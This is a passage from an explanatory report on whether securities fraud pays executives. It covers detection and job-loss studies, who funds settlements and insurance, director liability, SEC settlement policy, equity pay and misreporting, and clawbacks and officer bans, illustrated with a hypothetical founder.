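Amiram and colleagues therefore also did the calculation separately for each executive, assuming that all of them knew in advance exactly how much they would gain from the misconduct and how much they would lose if caught. In the draft, 78% of executives would expect to profit if the chance of detection were 5%, 55% if it were 25%, and 28% if it were 95%. In the published article, more than half would profit if the chance were 31%. Amiram and colleagues took the 25% chance of detection from an earlier version of the Andersen research, though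 Accounting Today's *Study finds cooking the books can pay off, caught or not* presented it as one of the study's findings.

These figures cover only misconduct that came to light. Hidden frauds may involve smaller gains, and might also have cost less if discovered. Amiram and colleagues deliberately chose class actions and restatements with very large price falls. In the class actions they chose, share prices fell by an average of 46% after adjusting for the market, compared with 5% in class actions generally. Executives in more typical cases probably lose less on their shares.

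### Why the two studies give different answers

The studies mostly describe different people. Everyone Karpoff and colleagues followed had faced a government case. In the 2018 draft, 462 of the 499 executives came from class actions and restatements chosen because neither the SEC nor the Department of Justice was pursuing them. Only the 37 executives in the SEC sample resemble the people Karpoff and colleagues studied, and the two studies' results largely agree for these groups. In that small SEC sample, more than 90% lost money overall and three people (8.1%) profited.

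Some of the executives in the other two samples may have done nothing wrong. Restatements do not show who was at fault, so the draft treats each company's chief executive and finance chief as responsible. A chief executive who corrected an honest mistake, kept his job and received a bonus would count as having profited from misconduct. Judges had also dismissed almost half of the class actions. Without those suits, the share of executives who profited in the class action sample falls from 24.1% to 14.0%.

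Amiram and colleagues left out people under criminal investigation, nine of the 116 they had identified in SEC cases, because they could not put a monetary value on prison. Even if all nine had lost heavily, adding them would lower the 8.1% only to 6.5%. But the omission greatly affects the size of the losses, because it excludes the most severe punishment. They also did not count disgrace and other nonfinancial harms.

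Once the government acts, the expected prison time is substantial. In Karpoff and colleagues' study, 28% of the people in enforcement actions faced criminal charges, and the average jail term was 4.3 years. If everyone charged had been jailed for that long, the average across the whole group would be 1.2 years. The true figure is lower because some of them avoided jail. For Hadley, who earns $2 million a year, 1.2 years in jail would mean losing $2.4 million in pay as well as her freedom. But prison is much less likely when she is deciding whether to lie, because the government may never act. If 13% to 27% of frauds end in an enforcement action, and 28% of the people in those actions face charges, the chance of prosecution is roughly 4% to 8%.

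The job-loss rates of 93% and 39% also differ because the researchers tracked executives for different lengths of time. Amiram and colleagues counted only departures from one year before the news broke to two years after. Beneish, Marshall and Yang's *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (2016) lists earlier estimates of the share of chief executives who lose their jobs after misreporting, which range from 29% to 88%. The highest estimate is for chief executives named in SEC court filings, and the lowest is for founders. In the paper's own data on intentional misreporting, 244 of 427 chief executives (57%) kept their jobs.

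Correia and Klausner's comparison is fairer because it covers all three kinds of case over similar periods of about three years. They found that 64% of chief executives named in SEC cases left their posts, compared with 56% in settled class actions and 34% after restatements without litigation. In the SEC cases, 17% of chief executives gave up the post but stayed at the company in another role, usually as a director. SEC cases tend to involve worse misconduct, which could explain some of the gap, but SEC cases still increased the chance of departure after Correia and Klausner controlled for signs of how serious the misconduct was.

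The studies also cover different periods. Karpoff and colleagues' data end in 2006, while Amiram and colleagues' begin in 2003, when critics say prosecutors were losing interest in corporate executives. Comparing the two studies cannot show whether punishment became weaker, because they looked at different groups of people.

Karpoff and colleagues' results are good evidence that a government case is a severe punishment. They do not show that the threat of a case deters fraud, because deterrence also depends on how likely a case is and how much the executive gains in the meantime. Amiram and colleagues' results suggest that discovery alone is a much weaker threat, though the share of executives who profit is uncertain. According to the 2018 draft, however, the average executive lost money after discovery, and the system may deter most managers while still tempting those who like risk. If a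 company corrects its accounts without attracting the SEC's attention, the people responsible may keep their jobs and bonuses.

An executive's motive for misleading investors affects both the gain and the punishment. NTU Singapore's *What Drives Corporate Fraud — and How Much It Costs* (2025) describes a study of 258 SEC cases from 2004 to 2021. Executives who misreported for personal wealth made over $4 million on average, about five times as much as those in other cases. Executives were less likely to lose their jobs when the aim was to meet market expectations or raise money for the company. Hadley has both motives, since the same deal pays her and funds Pellam.

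Pellam's board may also be slow to remove her, because founders can be hard to replace and often have power over the directors who would have to dismiss them. Beneish and colleagues found that boards were about 15% more likely to keep a chief executive when outside directors had also sold unusually large amounts of stock during the misreporting. They studied public companies, but Pellam's directors would have a similar conflict if they sold shares to the same funds.

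## Who pays when a company is penalised?

Suppose an airline tests Pellam's scanner, the truth about the 98% figure comes out, and Pellam agrees to pay the deceived funds $10 million. If the funds now own 40% of Pellam, they are in effect paying $4 million of their own compensation. Hadley still owns 30%, so her shares lose $3 million in value. The other $3 million falls on employees and early investors who misled nobody.

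Hadley bears a sizeable part of the cost only because she is a founder. At a large listed company, the executives who made the false statement often own less than 1% of the shares, so they bear almost none of what the company pays.

### Where the settlement money comes from

When the SEC fines a company, the money comes out of shareholders' funds. Class actions often cost far more. The SEC settled with Citigroup for $75 million over its conduct around the 2008 financial crisis, while investors settled for $1.3 billion, according to The D&O Diary's *Class Action Litigation Professor Coffee and Judge Rakoff* (2015).

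Insurers pay most of the settlement in a typical securities class action. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions*, examined suits filed between 2006 and 2010, of which 253 had settled. The insurer paid the whole settlement in 58% of these settled cases, part of it in 28% and nothing in 15%. Insurers paid a smaller share of the largest settlements, perhaps because these exceeded the policy limits.

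Officers contributed their own money to only 2% of the settlements. When they did, the median payment was $600,000 and the largest was $30 million. In the 60 cases where the SEC had fined or barred people over the same conduct, an officer contributed to the class action settlement in only five, so weak evidence against officers doesn't explain why so few paid.

### Investors paying themselves

Arlen and Carney argued in *Vicarious Liability for Fraud on Securities Markets* (1992) that executives commit this kind of fraud for their own benefit and that shareholders do not want it. On that view, a payment by the company punishes the wrong people. Coffee added in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* (2006) that the payment hardly compensates anyone, because diversified investors both fund and receive it. Lawyers call this the circularity objection.

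If a listed company pays $40 million to settle a class action and the investors' lawyers take a quarter, $30 million is left for people who bought shares at the inflated price. A pension fund that owns 5% of the company and made 5% of those purchases receives $1.5 million, but its shares lose $2 million in value because of the payout. The fund is $500,000 worse off, which is its 5% share of the lawyers' fees.

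Index funds do worse because they hold shares in almost every company but trade little, so they make few purchases that qualify for compensation. *What's Goldman Sachs Doing in a Place Like the Supreme Court* (2021) estimates that their investors pay about $20 for every dollar they recover. It recommends that index funds ask courts to treat these claims as derivative actions, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company.

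When insurance covers a payout to shareholders, shareholders still fund it indirectly, because the company pays the premiums. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies pays a little towards all of their premiums.

The objection is weaker for investors who are not diversified. Someone who put most of their savings into one company at the inflated price and sold after the crash receives money that comes almost entirely from others. The objection also concerns compensation more than deterrence. Even if investors only pay themselves, the prospect of the payment could discourage fraud by leading someone to watch the executives more closely.

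### How executives avoid paying

Most large US companies promise to indemnify their executives, meaning they will cover legal costs and settlements arising from the job. Delaware, where many of these companies are incorporated, allows this only for executives who acted in good faith. Companies usually also pay the lawyers' bills as they arrive. If a court later finds that an executive acted in bad faith, the executive must repay the money but may no longer have it.

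D&O insurance covers much of what remains. The policies exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion usually applies only after a final judgment that the executive can no longer appeal. Until then, Hadley's insurer pays her lawyers, and if she settles, there is no such judgment and the exclusion doesn't apply. The investors suing her also have reason to settle, because proving fraud at trial could remove the insurance money they hope to collect.

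Insurers at first covered only executives, but most policies for listed companies now also cover the company in securities cases. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Litigation Trends* (2018), this has probably made settlements larger, because fully insured defendants will often settle at any price within the policy limits.

Coffee wanted to exempt companies from these private suits, leaving executives as the main defendants. An insurer could then threaten to invoke the fraud exclusion in settlement talks, and the executive might have to add her own money to settle. The D&O Diary's *A Modest Proposal for Securities Litigation Reform* (2006) quotes him as saying that at this point "real deterrence begins to be generated". But executives have much less money than companies, so deceived investors would probably recover less.

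The SEC's standard settlement terms forbid individuals to let an employer or insurer pay their civil penalties. The share that others pay (i in the deterrence formula) is therefore close to zero for an SEC penalty against an executive personally, compared with close to one in a typical class action. As a result, a $1 million SEC penalty may deter an executive more than a $100 million class action.

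### Outside directors

Outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, are supposed to supervise its executives, but they almost never pay out of their own pockets when they fail to. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Because settlements often hide who paid, they also interviewed lawyers at 91 firms, along with insurers and brokers.

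They found 13 cases, while investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. The largest payments followed the accounting frauds at WorldCom, where twelve directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $13 million to settle the securities claims. In both cases the lead investors insisted that the directors use their own money.

Only one of the 13 cases involved payments after a trial. In that case, a Delaware court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railway car leasing company, had agreed to sell it without informing themselves properly. According to the public account, the family that controlled the buyer paid the damages and asked only that each director give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

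Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured director faces a serious risk only when the company is insolvent and has too little insurance to cover the likely damages, the claim is unusually strong or very large, and the people most at fault are wealthy enough to be worth pursuing. Their data end in 2005, but a later study by Klausner and colleagues suggests that little changed, since no outside director had paid in any of the cases filed between 2006 and 2010.

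This protection may be sensible. Directors who fear losing their homes may refuse to serve or become too cautious, and Black and colleagues argue in a companion article (2006) that near-zero personal liability can be justified. But the protection also means that a director's main personal reasons to question a chief executive are to protect their reputation and to avoid the time and trouble of a lawsuit.

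### What the company itself loses

Legal penalties are a small part of what a company loses when its fraud is exposed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff and colleagues measured how far share prices fell, relative to the market, on the days when news of each case emerged. They subtracted fines, class action settlements, and the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the company's value, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. To estimate the inflation, they took each company's largest write-off during the enforcement period and scaled it by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

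| Source of the loss | Total for 384 companies | For each $1 of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an accurate value | $37.4bn | $1.00 |
| Fines and class action settlements | $13.6bn | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | $101.5bn | $2.71 |
| **Total** | **$152.5bn** | **$4.08** |

Lost reputation here means that customers, suppliers and lenders demand better terms or go elsewhere. It also includes the cost of new controls and of managers' time. Legal penalties were small partly because regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies in the full study, and the median fine was $890,000.

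The reputation loss is calculated as whatever the other categories do not explain, so it includes any errors in them. If false accounts had hidden a failing business, for example, investors who learn the truth may lower their forecasts by much more than the write-off suggests, and the method would count the difference as lost reputation. Karpoff and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by assuming that market-to-book ratios were 50% higher, and the estimated reputation loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. Very large companies also dominate the totals. The median company lost $21 million of value in total, compared with an average of $397 million.

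A loss this large may still have little effect on the person deciding whether to lie. Suppose a false statement adds $100 million to a listed company's value. On these averages, the company would lose that $100 million and another $308 million if the lie were exposed. A chief executive who owns 0.5% of the shares would bear about $1.5 million of the additional loss, or less if she sold some shares first. If she would lose a $2 million-a-year job by telling the truth, she could still be better off lying. A founder like Hadley usually has a larger stake, but if Pellam is worth little without the false figure, telling the truth would also destroy most of that stake's value.

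Shareholders bear most of the loss, so they have reason to want directors who will prevent fraud. A board can hire stricter auditors, give staff a way to report problems, and change how executives are paid or dismiss them, often for less money than a government agency would spend monitoring the company from outside. The threat of losing $4 for every $1 of inflated value could therefore reduce fraud even if executives bore none of the loss, provided directors act for shareholders. The large reputation loss is strong evidence that boards ought to monitor executives, but it doesn't show that they do, and directors are often close to the chief executive and well protected by insurance.

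Reputation also does little to protect people who do not trade with the company. Karpoff and colleagues note that companies lose little or no reputation over environmental violations, where the victims are often not customers. Airlines that learned the truth about Pellam's scanner would probably stop buying it, because a missed crack would do them serious harm. Buyers have less reason to abandon a product that mainly endangers other people.

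### Settling without admitting anything

The SEC settles most of its cases, usually without requiring the defendant to admit the allegations. A settlement saves the agency the cost of a trial and removes the risk of losing. The defendant avoids an admission that private investors could use in their own suits and that might endanger insurance cover. In fiscal 2026, no defendant in an SEC case against a public company or its subsidiary admitted guilt, according to Legal 500.

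From 1972 until May 2026, the SEC required defendants who settled not to deny its allegations in public, because it didn't want to give the impression that it had punished people for things that never happened. When it repealed the policy, it also said it would not enforce the promises earlier defendants had made. The OCZ finance chief who settled in 2015 could now say publicly that the SEC's case against him was wrong.

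The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons for ending the policy. If a defendant broke the promise not to deny the allegations, the agency could only ask for the case to be reopened, and it knew of no instance in which it had done so. Social media had blurred the line between public and private statements. Most other federal agencies have no such rule, and the SEC expects to settle more easily without one.

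Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, presented the repeal as a matter of free speech, according to Reed Smith's *SEC Ends Decades-Old Gag Rule* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) points out that the agency based its decision on policy, not the First Amendment. Two federal appeals courts had upheld the rule.

The repeal could weaken deterrence because much of the punishment for fraud comes from other people's reactions. If Hadley settles and then tells investors in her next company that the SEC had no case, some of them may believe her, and no court will have ruled on who was right. The SEC thinks such denials will probably do minimal harm, and it never enforced the old promise, which suggests that the rule was weaker than it looked. But defendants may still have kept quiet for fear that the agency would reopen their cases.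 The change is too recent to know how many will speak out, or whether investors and employers will care.

### Whether to penalise the company at all

The SEC's current leaders largely accept that corporate penalties fall on the wrong people. According to The National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of Enforcement’s FY2025 Results* (2026), Atkins has criticised putting "record-setting penalties" ahead of protecting investors, and he wants more emphasis on individual wrongdoers. McGuireWoods' *SEC Enforcement Speaks in 2026* (2026) reports that the agency's revised enforcement manual bases corporate penalties on a 2006 SEC statement.

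Under that statement, the main considerations are whether the company benefited directly from the violation, and whether a penalty would compensate injured shareholders or harm them further. For Pellam, the two conflict. The false figure brought money into the company, which favours a penalty, but the funds that Hadley deceived would pay 40% of it.

The defence lawyer Ashwin Ram, in a guest post on The D&O Diary (2026), describes the SEC's case against the food company Archer-Daniels-Midland as a model for this approach. In January 2026 the agency accused the company and three former executives of shifting profit between divisions to make its nutrition business look more successful. The company paid $40 million. Two of the executives agreed to penalties and disgorgement, and one of them also agreed to a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director. The third is contesting the charges.

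The strategy is sound in one respect, since an SEC penalty against an individual is one of the few sanctions that nobody else can pay. Its weakness is that it assumes shareholders are innocent. Spindler (2019), in *Optimal Deterrence When Shareholders Desire Fraud*, argues that a company's existing owners benefit from an inflated share price, because outsiders can buy shares only from them or from the company. In his model, companies with poor prospects lie unless the law makes lying unprofitable, and a large enough fine on the company makes them tell the truth. The right size for the fine depends only on how many shares changed hands and how far the price fell.

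Karpoff and colleagues' averages allow a rough check on whether fraud really benefits owners. Let s be the fraction of the company that its owners sell while the price is inflated, and p the chance that the government acts. For each dollar of inflated value, the owners gain s dollars from their sales and can expect to lose 3.08p(1 − s) dollars on the shares they keep. Fraud therefore pays them as a group when

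s > 3.08p(1 − s)

If p is between 13% and 27%, as estimated earlier, they would have to sell roughly 29% to 45% of the company. Owners who trade often could sell that much during a two- or three-year fraud, but an index fund almost never would. The true threshold is probably higher, because owners also lose money when a fraud comes to light without any government action. Spindler is therefore right that some shareholders gain from fraud, but many long-term investors do not.

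Spindler also gives a reason to fine companies that does not depend on what shareholders want. Executives may not be able to pay a penalty large enough to deter, whereas a company usually can. Proving a case against an individual can also be harder than against the company, particularly in a large organisation where many people each knew only part of the truth.

Charging individuals may depend on the threat of a corporate penalty. Under the SEC's policy, a company can earn a smaller penalty by producing documents promptly and making its executives available to testify. Ram notes that this sets the company's interests against those of the executives under investigation. But a company that expects little or no penalty has less to gain from cooperating, so the SEC could find it harder to get evidence against individuals.

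## How does pay tempt executives, and do clawbacks and bans from office restrain them?

A penalty on a company reaches its executives mainly through the shares they own, but those shares also give them something to gain from a false statement. Boards pay executives in shares and share options so that they prosper when shareholders do. An executive can raise the share price by running the company better or by misleading investors, and if she sells before anyone finds out, she profits equally from either.

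An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. If the share price rises, the holder can buy at the fixed price and keep the difference, and if it falls, she can let the option lapse.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a false statement lifts them to $60. When the truth emerges, the shares lose that $10. Based on the average Karpoff and colleagues found, they lose another $3.08 for each dollar the false statement added, which leaves them at $19.20. The table shows what an executive would make by cashing in 100,000 shares or options at each point.

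| Holding | Before the lie | At the peak | After the truth emerges | Gain from selling at the peak | Loss from holding on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $5.00m | $6.00m | $1.92m | $1.00m | $3.08m |
| Options to buy at $50 | $0 | $1.00m | $0 | $1.00m | $0 |
| Options to buy at $10 | $4.00m | $5.00m | $0.92m | $1.00m | $3.08m |

An executive who sells at the peak makes an extra $1 million, whichever holding they have. The holdings differ only if the executive still has them when the price collapses. The options to buy at $50 become worthless again, while the shares lose more than half their original value. The table makes these options look slightly better than they are, because they had some value before the lie as a bet on future growth. Options to buy at $10 behave like shares, since their holder already has a lot to lose.

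Executives seem to sell shares before false accounts are corrected. Agrawal and Cooper (2015), in *Insider trading before accounting scandals*, compared more than 500 companies that later corrected their earnings downward with companies that made no correction. According to the CFA Institute's summary of the research, *Insider Trading before Accounting Scandals* (2016), top managers sold more shares during the misstated period. The increase came where the later correction was large, produced a loss, or covered more than four quarters. Kedia and Philippon (2005), in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, also found that insiders exercised options and sold shares during periods of suspicious accounting. Some may have sold only because their shares had risen. Selling is risky for a manager who knows the accounts are false, because it can add insider trading to the original offence and it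 draws investors' attention.

### Do options lead to misreporting?

Early research mostly linked stock options to misreporting. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found that companies were more likely to misreport when the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. Shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payments, salary and bonuses had no significant effect. Burns and Kedia's explanation is that options let an executive gain when the share price rises while limiting her losses if the misreporting is discovered (see the table's second row).

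Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, studied the wave of restatements at the end of the 1990s stock market boom. They found that misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive had very large holdings of "in the money" options, whose exercise price is below the market price. This is hard to reconcile with Burns and Kedia's explanation, because these options resemble the $10 options in the table, whose holder has a great deal to lose. Efendi and colleagues think executives were defending share prices that had risen too high. An executive in that position may expect to lose a fortune by reporting honestly, so lying can look safer. Misstatements were also more likely when the company was raising money, when a loan agreement required it to keep earnings well above its interest payments, or when the chief executive also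 chaired the board.

Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, found more manipulation among chief executives whose options were out of the money and who owned fewer shares. People may misreport to protect a fortune or to gain one, which could explain why large holdings and worthless holdings both appear to predict misconduct, but such opposite findings are also a reason to examine the research method more closely.

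Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted at least ten recent studies of whether equity pay is linked to accounting irregularities. Eight reported some positive link, but they disagreed about which kind of pay was responsible. Most compared companies that misreported with others of similar size in the same industry. These comparisons can mislead because boards do not grant options at random. A fast-growing young company may use more options and also have accounts that are easier to manipulate, so options and irregularities could appear together even if neither caused the other.

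Using data for 2001 to 2005, Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker compared 4,559 pairs in which the chief executives worked in similar circumstances but had different equity incentives. They found no positive link between stronger incentives and restatements, class actions or SEC accounting cases. If anything, irregularities were slightly less common where the incentives were stronger.

*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two features of an executive's holdings. Delta is the number of dollars she gains or loses when the share price moves by 1%. Vega is the number of dollars she gains when the share price's volatility rises by one percentage point. Shares have a high delta but almost no vega. Options have both, and those with an exercise price close to the market price have the most vega.

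A high delta, meaning that an executive's wealth is very sensitive to the share price, gives a cautious executive reasons both to misreport and not to, because she gains more from an inflated price and loses more in a collapse. A high vega, meaning that her wealth rises sharply with the share price's volatility, makes her less afraid of the collapse. In data on 2,446 companies from 1992 to 2009, misreporting rose with vega on all three measures used. The result held in comparisons of matched pairs and of each company with itself over time. Delta made no difference once vega was taken into account. The effect came from the terms on which companies had granted the options, not from later movements in the share price, so boards have some control over it.

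Davidson (2022), in *Who did it matters*, compared executives within the same company, which removes many differences between companies. Among 1,805 executives, those implicated in fraud cases had significantly stronger equity incentives than colleagues who were not. The colleagues' incentives were no different from those of executives at companies without fraud. However, investigators look for motive, so they may be quicker to implicate the person who made the most money.

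On balance, the case against pay that rewards risk is stronger than the case against share ownership in general. But none of these researchers could assign pay at random, and nearly all rely on misreporting that was detected. Hadley owns ordinary shares, so the 2013 findings suggest that her stake should make her cautious. But her sale weakens that caution because it lets her take money out at the inflated price.

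### Making executives sign

After Enron, Congress tried to make it harder for executives to blame their accountants. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report filed with the SEC. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue or misleading statement of material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls.

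Section 906 requires a second certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer acts willfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

An executive who has signed a certificate can hardly claim that the accounts were someone else's responsibility. Prosecutors must still prove what she knew, which can be difficult. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud. The certificates cover only reports to the SEC, so they do not apply to interviews or product launches, or to a private company like Pellam.

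### Recovering pay after misconduct

The same law introduced the first federal clawback, a power to recover pay that an executive has already received. Section 304 applies when a company must restate its accounts because of misconduct. The chief executive and the finance chief must repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that period.

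Executives can lose pay to a clawback even if they did nothing wrong. Porter (2022), in *SEC Showing Its Claws with Increased Focus on Recouping Executive Comp*, quotes a federal appeals court's view that "it is the issuer's misconduct that matters", meaning the company's. One judge on that court thought an intentional violation by any employee in the course of their work would be enough. This gives even an innocent chief executive a financial reason to supervise everyone else.

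Section 304 can also require executives to repay much more than they gained from the false accounts. In an example that Porter quotes, a chief executive bought shares at $2 and sold them at $10 the day before a restatement. The restatement then reduced the price to $9. Ordinary disgorgement would take the $1 a share that came from the false accounts, but under section 304 she owes the full $8. Another appeals court has ruled that companies cannot reimburse executives for these repayments, so this is one of the few costs of misreporting that executives can't pass on to shareholders.

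Section 304 is a severe sanction on paper, but the SEC has seldom used it. The agency first did so in 2007, when it recovered nearly $470 million from the former head of a health company over backdated stock options. It then brought scores of cases under chairs Mary Schapiro and Mary Jo White. Under Jay Clayton, it brought only about a dozen claims in more than three years, and only one was against an executive whom it did not also accuse of wrongdoing. The SEC used section 304 more often again under Gary Gensler. When the agency brings few cases, shareholders cannot bring their own, because courts have decided that only the SEC can sue under section 304.

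Several courts have also held that section 304 applies only if the company files a restatement. When AgFeed, an animal feed and hog company, went into bankruptcy instead of filing one, a court ruled that the section did not apply. An executive whose fraud destroys the company before it can correct its books may therefore keep pay that she would have lost if the company had survived.

### Recovering pay without fault

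In 2010, Congress ordered a clawback that would not depend on the SEC bringing a case, but the SEC did not adopt the regulation to implement it, Rule 10D-1, until October 2022. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the statute directs stock exchanges to make each listed company adopt, enforce and disclose a written clawback policy, or face delisting.

The company must recover any incentive pay that current or former executive officers received beyond what they would have earned under the corrected accounts, according to Crowe's *Accounting restatement*. The policy covers three years of pay and applies whether the misstatement was caused by fraud or an honest mistake.

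Even small accounting corrections can trigger recovery of executives' pay. Accountants distinguish a "Big R" restatement, where the error was material to accounts already published, from a "little r" restatement, where the error would become material only if the company left it alone or corrected it all in the current year. Porter, citing figures from the SEC's chief accountant, reports that little r restatements rose from 35% of all restatements in 2005 to 76% in 2020. If the rule excluded them, it would miss most corrections, and executives would have a reason to argue that an error was minor.

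Critics think the SEC's clawback rule goes too far. In *Erroneous Clawbacking*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) supported carrying out the law but voted against the rule because she considered it too broad and inflexible. Trotter, in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*, argues that Congress never authorised recovering pay after immaterial corrections. According to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*, Gensler answered that executives were never entitled to the money.

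Suppose the chief executive of a listed company earns a bonus of $400,000 if annual profit reaches $100 million, plus $20,000 for each further million. The company reports $120 million, so she receives $800,000. It later corrects the profit to $108 million, which would have earned her $560,000. Under Rule 10D-1, the company must recover the difference of $240,000. In the 12 months after the company publishes the false accounts, she also receives $2 million of shares on the sole condition that she stays in her job, and makes $3 million by selling older shares. The table compares the two clawbacks, assuming misconduct caused the error.

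| Item | She received | Rule 10D-1 recovers | Section 304 allows the SEC to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.0m | $0 | $0 |
| Bonus based on profit | $0.8m | $0.24m | $0.8m |
| Shares for staying in the job | $2.0m | $0 | $2.0m |
| Profit from selling older shares | $3.0m | $0 | $3.0m |
| **Total** | **$6.8m** | **$0.24m** | **$5.8m** |

Rule 10D-1 applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. It does not cover profits from selling shares at an inflated price, or ordinary options that an executive earns by staying in the job, even though they are the form of pay most strongly linked to misreporting.

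The rule also takes back only the excess, so on its own it has the same weakness as disgorgement without a penalty. It is still useful because recovery does not require proof of scienter, and the company is barred from reimbursing the executive. It can also reach executives whom the SEC would never pursue, such as those behind many of the restatements that Amiram and colleagues studied.

### How companies have responded

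Companies rarely claw back executives' pay. They invoked their mandatory clawback policies in two cases in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026). By comparison, 289 companies in 2024 and 235 in 2025 ticked the box on their annual reports that indicates a correction to earlier accounts. Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) reports that 142 companies ticked it in the first half of 2026 and four recovered pay.

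The department store chain Macy's recovered $600,000 in executive bonuses in April 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. In many other cases, companies may have had nothing to recover because the error did not affect the figure that determined the bonus. The clawback policies are also new. *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1* (Zischke and Sherman, 2025) describes 2025 as the first year in which boards might have to enforce them.

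The fall in corrections could mean that accounts have become more accurate, or that companies have become more reluctant to admit mistakes now that executives' pay is at stake. Part of the fall occurred because new auditors had raised the 2024 total by finding errors at former clients of BF Borgers, an audit firm the SEC sanctioned in May 2024. New auditors similarly found errors at Arthur Andersen's former clients.

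The best evidence so far on the rule's effects comes from a 2025 working paper by Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger, which uses data from 2019 to 2024. It compares companies that the rule forced to adopt a clawback with companies that already had one (Richter, 2025, *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*). The companies without an earlier policy hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings sooner. Their share prices rose by about 1% to 2% around the SEC's main announcements (University of Colorado Boulder, *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay*).

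Dambra and colleagues found no general rise in chief executives' pay and no shift away from performance-based pay, although critics had predicted that boards would raise pay to compensate executives for the risk or move it into forms that the rule does not cover. Some companies added performance measures to their pay plans. These results suggest that companies took the rule seriously. But more spending on accountants does not show that misreporting has fallen, and it is too early to know whether it has, because misstatements often take years to surface.

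Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, analysed the wording of 4,464 clawback policies that companies had adopted voluntarily between 2007 and 2013. They scored each policy on the kinds of pay and employees it covered, how long it lasted, what triggered it and how firmly it required the company to act. Companies with strong policies later had fewer restatements than similar companies with weak ones. Weak policies made no detectable difference compared with having no policy.

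Strong clawbacks may not be the only reason for the better results at companies that adopted them. A clawback makes pay riskier, because a chief executive can lose money through a subordinate's mistake, so by itself it should lead her to demand higher pay. Erkens and colleagues found that pay instead fell at companies with strong policies. They infer that these boards were also making other reforms, perhaps improving internal controls, which made such mistakes less likely. If so, requiring an unwilling board to adopt a clawback would achieve less than the results from voluntary adopters suggest. Rule 10D-1 would score well on compulsory enforcement, but less well on the kinds of pay it covers.

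Outsiders may soon find it harder to track clawbacks. In November 2026, the SEC proposed removing the clawback boxes from annual reports, along with some other clawback disclosures, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). Companies would still have to recover the money. The SEC's proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would also limit detailed pay disclosure to the chief executive and the finance chief, so shareholders would see less of what other executives had earned from the false figures.

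### Bans from office

An officer-and-director bar limits what an executive can earn in the future, unlike a clawback, which recovers pay she has already received. The test for imposing a bar is "unfitness" to serve. The law required "substantial unfitness" until 2002, when Congress removed "substantial" because it thought courts were setting the standard too high. Judges commonly consider how serious the fraud was, whether the person had broken securities law before, what position she held and whether she acted with scienter. They also consider how much she stood to gain and how likely she is to do it again. A bar can be permanent or last for a fixed number of years.

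Hadley would struggle to argue that she was fit to serve. She ran the company, had read the test results and was selling her own shares. A first offence would count in her favour and might persuade a judge to ban her for a limited term.

The SEC obtained bars against 119 people in fiscal 2025 and 124 the year before, according to the law firm Cooley. Many defendants accept a bar when they settle. In a case Davis Polk (2026) describes, the SEC alleged that a manufacturer's founder controlled seven private entities that provided most of the company's revenue, and that the company had hidden this from investors. He agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a five-year bar.

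Bans from office cover only public companies, and this gap matters most for founders like Hadley. A finance chief who has spent her career at listed companies could lose most of her future earnings, but a banned founder can still raise money for her private company and sell it to a larger firm. She would have to give up her posts before the company listed its shares, but she could remain its largest shareholder.

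The gap comes from the securities statutes, and other laws can allow broader bans. In 2022, a federal judge banned Martin Shkreli for life from the pharmaceutical industry, including private companies, in a competition case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and several states.

### False claims that leave the accounts correct

Suppose that Pellam were listed and Hadley had put the 98% figure in its annual report. Airlines buy the scanner, and Pellam records each sale correctly. When the truth comes out, orders collapse and customers demand refunds, but those losses normally belong in the next set of accounts. The sales figures in the old accounts are still correct, so Pellam has nothing to restate. Neither section 304 nor Rule 10D-1 therefore applies, and Hadley keeps the bonus she earned on sales won with the false figure.

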